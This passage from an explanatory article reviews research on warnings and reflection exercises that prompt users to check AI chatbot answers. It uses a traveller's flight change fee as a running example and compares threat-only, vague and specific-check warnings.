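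People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors. They missed significantly fewer than people who answered the "what if" questions, but not significantly fewer than people who had no exercise. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and tasks, associated the assumptions exercise with less accurate feedback than no exercise (p = 0.002). The experiment is therefore poor evidence that the exercise works. Users again misjudged what helped them, rating the "what if" questions as more helpful.

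Forced reflection can only draw on what the user already knows. Without AI, people in the meal experiment picked the right ingredient about half the time, so they had some knowledge to use. If the chatbot made the traveller guess the change fee before it answered, she would have no better way to choose between her guess and its answer. A required click that opens the fare rules would interrupt her just as much and give her the information she lacks.

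### One warning in three versions

Here are three warnings that the chatbot could show the traveller:

- **Threat only:** "This answer may be wrong. If it is, changing your flight could cost you hundreds of dollars."
- **Threat and a vague instruction:** The same, followed by "Please verify this information."
- **Threat and a specific check:** The same, followed by "Your ticket's fare rules give the exact fee. Open them here and look under 'Changes'. This takes about a minute. If they disagree with this answer, go by the fare rules."

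The closest evidence on the effect of a threat alone comes from Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment on flattery, in which a banner about harm to relationships worked no better than a milder one. Liao and Sundar tested a warning icon that indicated a possible error without describing any harm, and it did not reduce trust.

More researchers have tested vague instructions. Bo and colleagues' reminder to verify may have helped people with puzzles they could recheck, but it did little for their estimates of jars they could not see into. Knor and colleagues' disclaimers about verification did not significantly increase the number of people who chose to check. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments in which the type of disclaimer had no effect on how people perceived AI-generated scientific texts. Yu and colleagues' cues had the most encouraging results, but their clear effect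 was on intentions.

No published experiment appears to have compared a specific check with the other two versions, so the design of the third warning is inferred from separate findings. Research on fear appeals supports messages that explain why an action works, Kim and colleagues found that sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers, and Liao and Sundar's participants became more skeptical when they used a one-click check. The warning's link and time estimate make her more likely to check, "under 'Changes'" helps her find the mistake, and the last sentence tells her what to do about it.

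A link without these instructions may not be enough. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page that contradicted its advice to Jake Moffatt, but he still relied on the advice. People may also skip a check that is quick and decisive. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether a court case exists, and lawyers have a professional duty to do so. Yet a public database cited by Blanchard and colleagues had recorded 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026.

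The company also has to know which check to recommend. An airline's own chatbot can link to the rules for the traveller's booking, but a general chatbot would have to find the right page among thousands of airlines and ticket types. If it misread her ticket, it may link to the wrong rules, and the check would confirm the mistake. It would be safer for a general chatbot to send her to the booking confirmation in her email, which does not depend on how the chatbot read her ticket.
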